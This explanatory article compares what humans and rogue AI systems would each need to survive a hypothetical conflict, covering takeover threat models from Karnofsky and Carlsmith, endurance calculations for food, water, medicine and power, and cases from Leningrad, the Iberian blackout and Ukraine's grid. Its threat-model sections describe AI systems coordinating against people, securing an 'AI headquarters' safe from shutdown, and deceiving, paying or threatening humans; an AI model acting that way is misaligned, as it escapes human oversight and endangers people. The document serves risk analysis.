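# What humans and machines each need to survive in a conflict between humanity and AI

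## The conflict in question and how the two sides are compared

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a conflict between humanity and AI is one in which AI systems act outside human control and people try to regain that control. Both sides would need physical supplies. People need food, clean water, medicine and surroundings that are not dangerously cold, hot or toxic. AI systems run on computer chips, which need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. The robots that AI systems would use to carry things, make repairs and fight need charging, spare parts and a factory to make those parts.

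Little research compares what humans and AI systems would each need to survive a conflict. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long and well-known analysis of how AI systems might take power from people, discusses the comparison in a footnote. It says that AI systems' conditions for survival "might be very different from those of humans", since they might back themselves up and biological weapons might not affect them. People, however, would be fighting in a world whose infrastructure they had built for their own use. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds much research on preventing a loss of control to AI, but very little on what to do afterwards. People have begun to rehearse responses. In an exercise that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, players acted as the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue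 AI agents.

No conflict between humanity and AI has happened, so most of the evidence on which side would outlast the other comes from blackouts, sieges, bombing campaigns and records of machine failures. These are analogies, and they may not hold in an actual conflict.

### The scenario

Suppose that AI systems of about human ability hold a large number of robots, some weapons and some infrastructure, such as power stations, data centres and factories. People know this and are using force to take them back. The systems' ability is human-level only as a rough average, so a system might be far better than any person at some tasks and poor at others. The systems have no nanotechnology (microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom) or anything else that would require new science. How the conflict began matters only where motives determine what counts as winning.

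Leaving out nanotechnology greatly changes what AI systems would need to survive. An online forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, explains why nanotechnology is so prominent in stories of AI takeover. With it, AI systems could prepare in secret, strike everyone at once and then do without people, leaving hardly any question about their supplies. Without it, they would have to build ordinary robots and factories, which other people could see and bomb, and they would still depend on the electrical grid and a small number of data centres. The post also sketches a "no-miracle" route, in which AI systems gain power in one country through human allies, build robots that build more robots, and only then attack everyone else. It identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and guesses, without a supporting calculation, that the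 building phase would take around a year.

The scenario also does not require a sudden leap in what AI can do. Carlsmith lists five versions of such a leap, including a very fast one and one that leaves a single actor far ahead of the rest, and argues that serious danger could arise without any of them. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. These are rough personal judgements, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

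The robots are the part of the scenario furthest from the present. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) counts a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, but most are arms that stay in one place on a factory floor. Humanoid robots, which could in principle use the tools, doors and ladders that people use, are much rarer. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three different counts of shipments in the first half of 2026, from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) includes self-driving cars and drones when it warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

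### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an influential argument that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. Earlier arguments had relied on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human mind, which would invent weapons that nobody could resist. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, instead bases its argument on the number of AI systems there could be.

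The count starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky drew on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Then

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years of running time.

Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, and their number might pass a billion.

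In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, tried a similar count for a real company. It estimated that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. That output equals about 80 million people when measured by the speed of human thought. It equals between 2.4 and 24 million when measured by the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks that people had also done. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do.

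The supply of chips has since grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers that total the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. The 7 million workers needed about 480,000, so at the same ratio the five developers' chips together could support roughly 90 million. This is a crude calculation with the same enormous range of uncertainty, but Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions no longer seems far off.

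Karnofsky agrees that people could make a takeover harder by switching the servers off, because once the AI systems' aims were clear, people could attack the few places that held most of the servers. The AI systems would need what the essay calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build robots without risk of shutdown. They might get it through people they had paid, deceived or threatened, or hold it with military equipment they already operated.

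Karnofsky also assumes from the start that the AI systems would coordinate with one another against people, which is a strong assumption. If they would, his argument shows that a serious contest would not require superintelligence. But he counts minds and says much less about how the AI systems would keep themselves supplied. Copies of a program cannot do physical work by themselves, and a headquarters needs electricity. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's computers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Carlsmith points out that a system can outperform the best individual workers and still lose to well-equipped human organisations, and that much depends on how far factories, vehicles and power grids can run without human labour.

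### What belongs to the machine side

The machine side means the AI systems in conflict with humanity, together with their robots, computers, power supply and factories. The definition has to include all of these because an AI system can't run without a working computer.

Some cases are borderline. AI systems that people still control are human equipment, however capable they are, and Carlsmith expects people to use such systems in their own defence. Humans who work for the machine side, whether for pay, from conviction or under threat, are harder to classify because they still have human needs. For questions of supply, it makes most sense to treat them as something the machine side depends on, since it would have to keep them fed and healthy or lose their labour. A power grid that feeds both hospitals and data centres belongs to whichever side can keep it running, and that may change.

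### Person, city, species; robot, fleet, industry

Neither side has a single set of needs. The needs change with the size of the thing that has to survive.

| Level | Human side | Machine side |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | A person, who needs water, food, warmth and sometimes medicine | A robot or server, which needs power, cooling and working parts |
| Working group | A city, which needs pumps, fuel, deliveries and repair crews | A robot fleet or data centre, which needs a steady flow of spares and someone to fit them |
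| Whole that renews itself | The human species, which needs enough people somewhere who can feed themselves and raise children | The industry behind the machines, which needs mines, power plants, chip factories and the knowledge to run them |

Many quick verdicts on who would win take a fact from one row of the comparison and draw a conclusion about another. For instance, the fact that robots do not eat, drink or catch diseases does not show that machines would outlast people, because robots still need spare parts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with Cotra, the robotics journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down. Lee accepts that an AI which needed only a thousand robot bodies could go on repairing and replacing them if a factory kept sending motors. If the motors stopped coming, the whole fleet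 would fail within weeks. The industry that makes the motors is also vulnerable. Lee suggests that if everyone who works in chip-making disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra thinks AI systems could pick up such knowledge much faster. The two disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems have enough robots and industry to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

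The matching mistake about people is to assume that, because a person dies after some days without water, cutting the water supply would kill all of humanity in a fortnight. Humanity has no single water supply. People drink from wells, rivers and rain tanks in places that no shared network reaches, so an attack on pumping stations could empty a city without putting the species in danger of extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, argues more broadly in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out every human would not be easy.

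A conflict that humanity survives as a species could still do serious harm to a city. Vermeer and colleagues describe an attack by hijacked robots and vehicles on the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It would put a million people in direct danger and disrupt a third of US container shipping. Trained repair workers might also be scarce if robots had already taken over much of that work.

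### Endurance time, binding need and recovery threshold

Three measures make it possible to compare things as unlike as a hospital patient and a chip factory. Endurance time is how long a person, city, robot fleet or data centre keeps working after a supply stops. If S is the usable stock and u is the rate of use, then

T = S/u.

S includes only usable supplies, so food in a warehouse behind enemy lines is excluded. Rationing lowers the rate of use, u, and lengthens T. If new supplies still arrive at a rate r smaller than u, T becomes S/(u − r).

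Most things need several supplies at once, and each has its own endurance time. The binding need is the one with the shortest:

T = min(S₁/u₁, S₂/u₂, S₃/u₃, …).

Suppose a data centre loses its grid connection and its deliveries on the same day, with three days of generator fuel, 10 days of coolant and two years of spare parts. It fails after three days, when the fuel runs out, and extra coolant or parts would not delay that. Shutting down half the computers might stretch the fuel to nearly six days. If the operators had stored 12 days of fuel, coolant would run out first and the site would fail on day 10. Attackers and defenders would both look for the supply that runs out first, which can change whenever someone adds to it.

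Endurance time measures when failure begins, but not whether it is permanent. A data centre that has run out of fuel can often restart when a tanker arrives, while a person who has died of thirst cannot be revived. In a long conflict, the recovery threshold may matter more. This is the smallest surviving population or industrial base that can grow back, so it doesn't apply to a single person or robot. A population grows back when births exceed deaths, and an industry does so when it makes machines faster than they wear out.

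If robots last five years on average, about a fifth of a mature fleet wears out every year, and factories must make that many to keep the fleet the same size. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, by IFR's count. At that pace, replacing the whole stock of 5 million would take a little over eight years. But that pace depends on the entire world economy, including people. A surviving tenth of the industry would probably make much less than a tenth of the robots, because it might lack the only plant that produced a certain bearing or chip. Below some size, the industry would make robots more slowly than they wore out, and it would shrink away even if nobody attacked it again.

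A side could therefore win every battle and already be below its threshold. For example, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, warns that an AI system "takes a risk" if it kills all humans before it can do everything its own supply chain requires.

The comparison has to establish what would stop each side from functioning and how soon, what each could rebuild and from how small a remnant, and what each is fighting for. The goals matter because a side that only has to survive can succeed despite far greater losses than a side that has to rule.

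## What people need to stay alive and how long they last without it

Lack of air kills people fastest, within a few minutes. Cold or heat is usually next, followed by thirst and then hunger, which can take about two months. For people who depend on a medicine, survival time without it varies with the drug.

### Air, warmth and water

*How Long to Starve*, a notice printed in 1872, put survival at five minutes without air and a week without water. Neither figure was measured, but both are close to what doctors expect today. Brain damage usually begins after four to six minutes without oxygen. An attacker can cut off a city's water but not its air, so air matters mainly in sealed places such as bunkers. A resting person breathes out about 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. In a sealed room of 30 cubic metres, one person would raise the carbon dioxide level to 5%, enough to make breathing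 laboured, in about three days. Ten people would do so in less than eight hours, so a crowded shelter needs ventilation.

Cold can kill within hours. A person in near-freezing water may lose consciousness in half an hour, while someone with dry clothes and a roof may last indefinitely. In hot weather the limit depends on humidity, because sweat cools the body only when it evaporates. Physiologists long thought that people could survive for about six hours at a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of 35 °C. In later experiments at Pennsylvania State University, even young, healthy volunteers began to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures of around 31 °C in humid air. People in cities rely on buildings, fuel and electricity to keep them at a safe temperature. An unheated flat in a hard winter can become dangerous for infants and frail old people within a day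 or two.

A person who takes neither food nor fluids dies of dehydration in about a week, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany. Heat, hard work or diarrhoea would shorten that time.

Aid agencies plan relief with Sphere's *Water Supply, Sanitation and Hygiene Promotion*, which gives these daily amounts for each person:

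| Use | Litres per person per day |
|---|---|
| Drinking and water in food | 2.5–3 |
| Basic hygiene | 2–6 |
| Basic cooking | 3–6 |
| Total for basic needs | 7.5–15 |

The usual minimum target is 15 litres of water per person per day, though 7.5 may do for a short time in a drought. These are working rules with little research behind them. The UK Health Security Agency's *Minimum water requirements* looked for the least that people need during a seven-day national power cut. It screened 5,118 articles and found four relevant reviews, none of which had identified a study of the minimum needed to stay alive. It did find weak evidence that young children have less diarrhoea when their families get more water.

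People in cities with piped water often use well over 100 litres a day. A waterworks takes water from a river, reservoir or well, filters it, kills germs with chlorine and pumps it into the pipes. It needs chemicals, spare parts and power, and in many cities the taps run dry soon after the pumps stop. People may still find other water to drink. Sphere advises agencies that cannot supply enough clean water to put quantity before quality, because even water of middling quality prevents dehydration. In a city on a river, disease from dirty water would probably kill more people than thirst would.

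### Food

The best records of survival without food come from hunger strikes, because strikers keep drinking and someone records the dates. Melaugh's *The Hunger Strike of 1981* lists ten Irish republican prisoners who died after 46 to 73 days, with a median of 61. *Intermittent Fasting*, a review of research on fasting, mentions two Irish strikers who died in 1920 after 74 and 76 days. The study of the German hunger strike gives a longer average of two to three months for a person of normal weight. Since all ten prisoners in 1981 died within two and a half months, two months seems the safer figure for planning.

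People in a war may not survive even that long. The ten were men aged 23 to 30 who did no heavy work and lived indoors. Another striker, Brendan McLaughlin, came off the strike after 12 days with a perforated ulcer and internal bleeding. Long fasting can also cause memory loss, delusions and clouded consciousness, so starving people may be unable to work or make decisions long before they die. When food arrives, survivors who eat too much too soon can die from a disturbance of the body's chemistry.

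A common planning figure for an adequate ration is 2,100 kilocalories a day. A kilogram of grain holds roughly 3,500, so a city of one million needs about 600 tonnes of grain a day, or 24 loads for a 25-tonne lorry. Shops hold only a few days' supply of many foods because they expect constant deliveries. Those deliveries depend on mills, warehouses and farms. Most large farms need diesel and nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas or coal. Synthetic nitrogen helps feed roughly half of humanity. If farms run short of diesel or fertiliser, the effect appears at the next harvest, not in shops that week. In December 2026 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported that expensive fertiliser and fuel were already discouraging farmers from planting, and that South Africa's maize area might shrink by about 10%, partly because of input costs.

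The world as a whole has far more food in store than any city. According to ПРАЙМ's *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), a Russian wire report, FAO now expects cereal stocks of 979.9 million tonnes at the end of the season, a record, and annual use of 2,974 million tonnes. Dividing stock by use gives the world's endurance time for cereals:

979.9 ÷ 2,974 × 365 ≈ 120 days.

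FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026), published a month earlier, put stocks at 32.4% of a year's use, or about 118 days.

These day counts cover all uses of grain, and much of it goes to animals and industry. In FAO's forecast for 2025/26, people eat only about 15% of coarse grains (maize, barley, sorghum and similar crops), while livestock eat 59%. If people ate all the stored cereals themselves, the world's 8.3 billion inhabitants would have about 118 kilograms each, enough for a little over six months at 2,100 kilocalories a day, without any new harvest or other food. Poor countries would gain less from diverting grain from livestock, because their people already eat more of it directly. People in low-income countries that are short of food eat an average of 72 kilograms of coarse grains a year, compared with 28 worldwide.

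Distribution is the harder problem. About a sixth of the cereals the world uses are traded across borders. Much of this year's increase in stocks is wheat in Russia and Ukraine, where FAO says disrupted exports have caused grain to pile up. That grain counts toward the world total, but a city that was expecting it cannot use it.

Some countries could hold out much longer. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) estimated how long the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once. Food stocks in September, their lowest point of the year, would last 21 to 22 months, and December stocks would last almost 70 months. These estimates assume strict rationing, much less waste, no use of edible crops for animal feed or fuel, and undamaged infrastructure. The last assumption is the least likely to hold in a conflict with AI. Most of the stored calories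 are in maize and soybeans, which people would have to transport, process and distribute.

### Medicine

Most people can go without medicine for a long time, but a shortage can kill some groups within a predictable time. People whose kidneys have failed usually have dialysis three times a week, using a machine that removes waste, potassium and excess fluid from their blood. When treatment stops, potassium can build up until it stops the heart. A patient with no remaining kidney function typically dies within one or two weeks. Patients cannot store up sessions, and each one takes about four hours and roughly 120 litres of purified water. Treatment alone therefore uses about 360 litres a week per patient, compared with Sphere's minimum of 105 litres a week for all of a person's ordinary needs.

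Insulin is different because patients can store it. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Without injections, acids build up in their blood, often within a day or two, and most would die within days or a few weeks. A patient with 30 days' supply at home when deliveries stop would probably be dead within two months. Smaller doses and a diet very low in carbohydrates might keep the patient alive somewhat longer. Before insulin became available in 1922, doctors used near-starvation diets to keep some children alive for months.

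Three companies make most of the world's insulin, using genetically modified bacteria or yeast in large sterile tanks. They need purified water, steady power, glass containers and refrigerated transport. Unopened insulin can last a year or more in a refrigerator but only about a month at room temperature, so a power cut can shorten its life. Losing antibiotics or anaesthetics would also kill people, but how soon would depend on when people became infected or injured.

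### A city of one million

The table below applies these figures to an imaginary city of one million people that loses piped water and all deliveries on the same day, in mild weather. The stocks and patient numbers are assumptions, and the patient numbers are plausible for a rich country.

| Need | Assumed stock and use | Endurance time | When deaths would probably begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Open air | No limit | None from this cause |
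| Warmth | No heating needed | No limit; a day or two in a hard winter | None; within days in a hard winter |
| Water | 12 litres a head, used at 3 litres a day | 4 days | Second week |
| Food | 12 days of full rations, eaten at half the normal rate | 24 days | About the sixth week, the frail first |
| Insulin | 30 days' supply for 5,000 people | 30 days | Fifth week |
| Dialysis | No stored treatment for 1,000 people | 2–3 days | First or second week |

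Water limits how long the city as a whole can survive. Dialysis would lapse sooner, but only one resident in a thousand depends on it. The food would be of little help without water, and the residents' water stock would last less than a day if they used the full Sphere rate of 15 litres per person per day.

Simple equipment could change the result. Sphere assumes that a hand pump gives 17 litres a minute and runs for about eight hours a day, or 8,160 litres. About 245 pumps would therefore supply two litres a head, and with that much arriving each day the stored water would last

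12 ÷ (3 − 2) = 12 days.

With about 370 pumps, the city could meet its minimum drinking needs for as long as the wells kept producing, and food would then limit how long people survived. But each pump would serve about 2,700 people, while Sphere's maximum is 500. Meeting that standard would take 2,000 pumps. People would also have to carry the water home, and many old or sick residents could not. In a hard winter, heating might fail before water did.

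### The siege of Leningrad

The siege of Leningrad, now St Petersburg, shows how a city stretched its supplies and how its people suffered as a result. German forces cut the last land route on 8 September 1941, while Finnish troops held the north, and the siege lasted until 27 January 1944. About 2.5 million people were inside. On 12 September, Dmitri Pavlov, the official Moscow sent to manage the food, found enough flour and grain for 35 days, meat for 33, fats for 45 and sugar for 60. At the rate of use at the time, the bread would have run out in mid-October.

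The authorities made it last by cutting the ration again and again:

| From | Bread for manual workers (grams a day) | Bread for adult dependants (grams a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1941 | 600 | 300 |
| 12 September | 500 | 250 |
| 1 October | 400 | 200 |
| 13 November | 300 | 150 |
| 20 November | 250 | 125 |
| 25 December | 350 | 200 |

Daily flour use fell from more than 2,000 tonnes in early September to about 510 in late November. By then bakers were padding the dough with cottonseed cake and cellulose. Even 125 grams of ordinary bread would have provided only about 300 kilocalories, and many people received little else.

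Rationing kept the bread supply going, but many people still starved. By Pavlov's count, hunger killed about 11,000 people in November, 53,000 in December and almost 200,000 in January and February together. The worst weeks began about two months after the lowest ration came in. That roughly matches the survival times in the hunger strikes, although these people had some food and were also cold. The Soviet authorities put the total at about 632,000 deaths, but many historians believe it was 800,000 or more.

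A gap in the blockade did much to keep the survivors alive. Boats crossed Lake Ladoga, east of the city, until it froze, and from late November lorries drove over the ice. They brought in about 360,000 tonnes of cargo that winter and carried out more than half a million people by April. Evacuation saved those who left and reduced the number of people the city had to feed. Soldiers and some workers received larger rations, and in spring residents grew vegetables in parks and squares. The waterworks largely failed in January, but people drew water through holes in the river ice, and hunger killed far more of them than thirst.

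Leningrad is an imperfect analogy for a city besieged by machines. It had an army, a functioning government and a country outside still sending food. An enemy with many drones might have closed the ice road. But the machines would need fuel and spare parts to keep up a blockade for more than two years.

### Why the species is tougher than the city

A blockade works on a city because a million people rely on a few roads, pipes and warehouses. Humanity as a whole has no such bottleneck for food or water. More than three billion people live in areas their governments classify as rural, and the world has several hundred million farms, most of them smaller than two hectares.

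Farmers can also restart production from stored seed. Wheat and rice growers can keep part of a harvest to sow, and if a crop fails in one region, other regions still have seed. Farmers who buy hybrid maize seed every year are more vulnerable, because grain saved from a hybrid crop usually yields less when sown. Rural areas depend on cities for medicines, tools and much else, and refugees could quickly empty a village's stores. To kill everyone, an attacker would still have to reach an enormous number of separate places, or use something that spreads by itself or alters the whole environment.

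### Farming without industry

Scattered farms could keep humanity going only if they produced enough food without factory-made inputs. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to estimate whether they could. Written partly by members of ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, it considers a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure that halts most industry. The possible causes it lists include a coordinated cyberattack, which the machine side could plausibly launch.

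Researchers studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. They divided the world's farmland into small map squares and, for each crop, used a statistical model to relate yield to fertiliser and manure, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, while allowing for climate and soil. Then they reduced the inputs and recalculated the yields. In the first year, when farmers could ration leftover fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, modelled yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, the loss was 35% to 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries, where many farmers use fewer industrial inputs, would lose less.

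Even after losses of that size, the world might still grow enough food to keep everyone alive. Feeding 8.3 billion people 2,100 kilocalories a day from cereals alone would take about 1,800 million tonnes a year. The 2026 harvest is about 3,000 million tonnes, so applying the model's long-term losses to all cereals would leave between 1,560 and 1,950 million. Other foods would add to that. But this rough calculation ignores waste and seed, and assumes that no grain goes to livestock and that the harvest reaches everyone. Without diesel or working railways, a surplus in one region could rot while cities elsewhere starved.

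The model is probably too optimistic. It uses differences between places to predict how one place would change over time. But a farmer in Iowa who lost diesel tomorrow would lack the hand tools, the skills and perhaps the oxen of a farmer who has always worked without a tractor, and might not be able to plant or harvest most of the land. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out improved crop varieties, for lack of data, probably makes their estimated losses too small. They also had to infer the use of machinery from how farmers till the soil. Earlier exploratory work that they cite suggested that yields could fall further, to preindustrial levels.

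Other choices in the model may make its estimates too pessimistic for some people. The researchers removed map squares with less than 100 hectares of a crop. Those squares produce only 1.6% to 3.2% of the total harvest, but they may include isolated farms that scattered survivors would rely on. Farmers could also adapt, for example by planting more soybeans, which take nitrogen from the air and so need less fertiliser. A conflict might also leave some regions with working industry, whereas in the model the whole world loses it.

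Where industry survived, people might not need farms for all their food. Richards estimates that bacteria grown on natural gas could supply all the calories the US population needs, using about 16% of the country's gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion of new factories. The bacteria would not provide complete nutrition, and the factories would have to be running before stored food ran out. The bacteria might help if crops failed under darkened skies, but not in a country that had lost its power grid.

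## Electricity, which both sides need

Most of a city's essential services run on electricity, and so does everything on the machine side. People can live without it, as nearly everyone did until the late nineteenth century, but a computer stops as soon as it loses power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in April 2026 that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), a little under 2% of the world's electricity, and only part of it went to AI.

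### What stops first

A grid stores very little electricity, so when it fails, anything without its own battery or generator stops at once. Lifts stall, and fuel stations can't pump petrol out of their underground tanks. The upper floors of tall buildings lose water when the building's pump stops, while lower floors may have it until the city's water towers drain, often within a day. Mobile-phone masts usually have batteries that last a few hours. Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer.

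Hospital generators start within about ten seconds, and many hospitals hold enough diesel for one to four days. Patients who use ventilators or oxygen machines at home may have only a few hours of battery. Manufacturers design most standby generators for short emergencies, and running one for weeks takes oil, filters and a mechanic. *Енергетика під ударами* (2026), an analysis by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, notes that a new generator doesn't help a hospital that lacks fuel, maintenance or the right wiring.

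A data centre has much the same kind of backup. Batteries power the computers for perhaps 5 to 15 minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start, and the fuel on site commonly lasts one to three days. After that the operators need deliveries. Diesel generators burn about 0.26 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh), so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) would need

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.26 litres ≈ 620,000 litres a day,

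or about 20 tanker loads. That is nearly as many lorries as it takes to bring a city of one million its grain.

Robots need far less electricity than data centres. A robot that draws 500 watts would use 10 kWh in a 20-hour working day, so 100 MW could power about 240,000 of them. A few kilowatts of solar panels in a sunny place could charge one robot. But most humanoid robots run for only a few hours on a full battery, so a fleet that lost its chargers would stop working the same day.

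Factories seldom have backup power for their main processes. In an aluminium smelter, the molten metal starts to solidify after four or five hours without power, and a restart can take months. In February 2021, a winter storm led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's chip factory in Austin, Texas, and the factory took more than a month to return to normal production.

| Time since the grid failed | People lose | The machine side loses |
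|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Lifts, traffic lights, fuel pumps | Factory tools, chargers, servers without batteries |
| Hours | Mobile phones, water on upper floors, home medical devices | Robots, as their batteries run down |
| One to four days | Piped water, chilled food, hospitals that get no fuel | Data centres that get no fuel |
| Weeks | Hospitals and pumps whose generators break down | Data centres whose generators break down |

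These times are typical, but individual sites vary a great deal. After the first day, the most important sites on both sides depend on diesel to keep running, so a long blackout also creates a diesel shortage. Ukraine's imports of petrol and diesel rose to nearly a million tonnes a month in December 2025 and January 2026. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes the increase mainly to generators.

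### The Iberian blackout and how a dead grid restarts

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their grid power. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The cause was excess voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. Many of them had been helping to hold it down, so each disconnection raised it further for the rest.

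ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes how the grid collapsed. Generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21 the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The collapse took 24 seconds, too little time for control room staff to stop it.

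Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate anything. Operators therefore begin with a station that can start by itself, which is called a "black start". They often use a hydroelectric dam, which needs only a battery or small generator to open its gates. The dam sends power along one line to a larger plant. As that plant starts up, operators connect customers a block at a time, because too much demand at once would slow the generators and make them disconnect again. After a long outage, every refrigerator and heater in a block switches on together, so the block draws more power than usual.

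Operators normally do this in several places, which creates separate islands of working grid. Before joining two islands, they must match the voltage, frequency and timing of the alternating current on both sides of the switch.

Hydroelectric stations in Spain and Portugal began the restart at 12:44, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2200 MW power production loss*. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) credits the recovery to gas and hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco. But some stations that should have managed a black start failed to, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also mentions communication problems between grid operators and large users.

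A restart during a war would probably take much longer than the Iberian one, where operators had undamaged equipment, neighbours with power to spare, and crews that nobody was attacking. Delay would also make the work harder, because the switches and radios in substations, where the grid changes voltage and routes power, run on batteries that last from several hours to about a day. Once the batteries are flat, someone has to visit each site.

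The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal killed few people. Officials reported eight deaths, four of them from fires, fumes or similar dangers of makeshift heat, light and power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained a statistical model on deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, mostly among women aged 85 and over. They detected no excess in Portugal. They also detected none in Spain over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died only a few days early. The weather was mild. After a typhoon blacked out parts of Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days, compared with 2.4% in Spain.

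### Months without power in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to nearly all of its 3.3 million people. The electricity company needed about 11 months to reconnect the last homes. A Harvard-led team surveyed 3,299 households and found that the average household had gone 84 days without electricity and 68 without water by the end of 2017. They used the deaths in those households to estimate 4,645 excess deaths across the island, with a range of 793 to 8,498. Researchers at George Washington University later used death records to produce a more reliable estimate of 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018.

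That is about one death for every 1,100 residents. The blackout did not cause all of these deaths, since the storm also wrecked homes and roads, but households in the survey attributed about a third of the deaths they reported to delayed or interrupted medical care. Many more people would probably have died without the fuel, food, generators and repair crews that came from the mainland United States. Still, the great majority of a modern population survived months without a grid. A data centre could keep running that long only with a steady supply of diesel or its own power station.

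### Ukraine's grid under attack

Unlike a hurricane, an enemy can strike again after each repair. Before 2022 Ukraine had roughly 38 GW of power plants that it could turn up or down on demand, according to the IEA. Russia has since occupied, destroyed or damaged much of that capacity. The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* reports 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Households went without power for 1,951 hours that year, more than a fifth of the time. In mid-January 2026 demand reached 18 GW, but the system could supply only about 11 GW.

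Between October 2025 and early March 2026, Russia damaged more than 9 GW of Ukraine's generating capacity, and crews partly restored 3.5 GW, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). Russia damaged about 1.8 GW per month and crews restored about 0.7 GW, so repair ran at roughly 40% of the pace of destruction. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has restored nearly half of the power generation Russia wiped out* (2026) quotes the energy minister as saying on 4 April that the restored total had reached 4 GW. More than 14,000 energy workers had taken part in the repairs. Warmer weather lowered demand, and from mid-March some days had no power restrictions. The government then aimed to restore 6.2 GW before the next winter, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*.

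The attacks intensified again in the autumn. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that three thermal power stations had stopped by early November. *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine’s energy grid in a single week* (Мирний, 2026) reports that those attacks caused 219 cases of damage or destruction at electricity, oil and gas sites. Repair crews had to stop work during air raids, and a drone injured three engineers in their service vehicle. On 25 November some areas were losing power for 16 hours a day, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки* (2026). Repairs have kept the grid running for more than four years, but crews make progress mainly when the attacks ease or demand falls.

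Repair time depends on what hit the equipment. OSW says crews can usually repair drone damage in anywhere from several hours to a dozen or so, because drones carry small warheads. Ballistic missiles can destroy a whole plant. In February 2026 Russia destroyed the Darnytska plant in Kyiv, which had supplied heat as well as power, and about 1,100 apartment blocks lost their heating permanently. Cuts elsewhere in the city forced staff to drain old heating systems, and when they refilled the pipes, many burst.

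Ukraine also had outside help. Imports covered about 20% of its electricity use that winter, and partners sent 114 shipments of equipment. In a conflict with AI, the machine side might get no such help, and humanity might not either if the conflict were worldwide.

### Why transformers are so hard to replace

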